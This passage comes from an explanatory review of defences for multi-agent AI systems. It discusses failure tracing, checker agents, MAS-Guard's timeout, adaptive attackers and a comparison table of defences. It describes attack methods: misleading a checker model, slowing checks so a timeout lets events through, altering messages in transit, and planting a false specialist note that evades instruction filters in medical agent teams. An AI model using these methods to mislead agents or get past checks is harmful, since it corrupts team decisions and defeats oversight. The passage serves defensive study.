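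Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, worked from records of failed runs. A language model can read such a record and identify the cause of the failure, but it tends to be less accurate on longer records. Their program, DuoTrace, first learns what successful runs look like. It then selects the most unusual 20 percent of steps in a failed run and passes them to the language model, along with the steps directly before and after each one.

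On 184 failed runs, the best combination of DuoTrace with another method identified the right agent 72.3 percent of the time and the right step 50.0 percent. Without DuoTrace, the same method scored 62.5 and 41.9 percent. On the subset with longer and more complex records, the DuoTrace filter also cut the time needed from 81 to 33 minutes, but the method still found the right step only 31.0 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but not to justify shutting down an agent automatically.

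Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unusual steps aren't always the cause of a failure. An agent may do something odd but harmless, while the real error looks normal. Tracing also starts only after someone knows a run has failed, so it can't uncover a false consensus that everyone has accepted.

If an attacker altered messages in transit, tracing may also lead an investigator to blame the honest agent that sent them. Signed messages would help the investigator avoid this mistake, so signing is useful after an attack as well as during one.

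### How much protection do these tests show?

#### Checkers can fail too

A language model that checks messages has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker may be able to mislead it too. Huang and colleagues' Inspector recovered most of the performance lost to errors, but misleading it would be especially serious because it could rewrite every message in the team. The Challenger adds no new hub, but it relies on agents that may be compromised. Naming one agent as safety lead helps when nobody is checking the system as a whole, but it gives an attacker an obvious target.

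Ordinary code is harder to mislead than a language model. An attacker can't get a signature check to accept the wrong key by wording a message persuasively. But code can't easily determine whether a plausible sentence is true, so a team that needs to catch false information will probably still need a language model or a person in the process.

A checker may also fail to respond in time. MAS-Guard has an optional time limit, and it lets an event through if the limit runs out before its checks finish. An attacker who could slow the checks down might therefore get past them. But if MAS-Guard blocked the event, the same attacker could stop the team's work. Holding up only irreversible steps, the compromise suggested for an absent employee, seems sensible here too.

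#### Attackers can adapt

Most of these tests used attacks prepared in advance. In the four-defence test, the researchers refined the attacks to get around the agents' prompts but did not adapt them to the defences. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* itself cites Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, in which attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues and Venkatesh and colleagues also leave adaptive attackers to future work. Their success rates are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

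A small change to an attack may be enough to get past a defence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested prompt injection in teams of agents that make medical decisions. One defence stopped both injections that gave the agents instructions, but a false note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31 percent of cases with one model and 44 percent with another. The paper's own defence checks the agents' interpretations against the patient's findings, removes those that fail and has the system decide again. Checks against evidence seem more promising here than filters for instructions, because the note contains no instruction for a filter to find.

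### Choosing defences for a team

The right combination depends on how and where the agents run. If the accounting firm's agents all ran in one program on its own computer, signing would add little. Narrow permissions and a check of the exchange rate against the tax office's own rules would probably help more. If another company hosted the reviewer, signing and a backup would become much more important.

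| Defence | Compromised agent | Altered message | Silence | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and provenance | Shows which agent sent a message, but the agent can sign lies | Detects changes and forged senders | No help, and rejected messages go missing | Helps find work based on a bad source |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the agent can do | Limit what a misled recipient can do | No help | Limit harmful actions, not false beliefs |
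| Timeouts, backups and circuit breakers | Help only if the agent stops responding | No help | Main defence, if the backup doesn't fail too | Prevent overload from repeated requests |
| Claim checking | Catches false claims, not harmful actions | Catches false claims if it has evidence | No help | Main defence, but costly |
| Influence monitoring (CASPIAN) | Can often name the agent | May detect the effects | Unlikely to help | Detects the spread but doesn't stop it |
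| Role and content rules (MAS-Guard) | Block actions and messages that don't fit the role | Help only if the altered message passes through the checks | No help | Block messages that break the rules |
| Tracing after a failure | Often names the agent | May blame an honest sender | Not tested for this | Helps decide what to repair |
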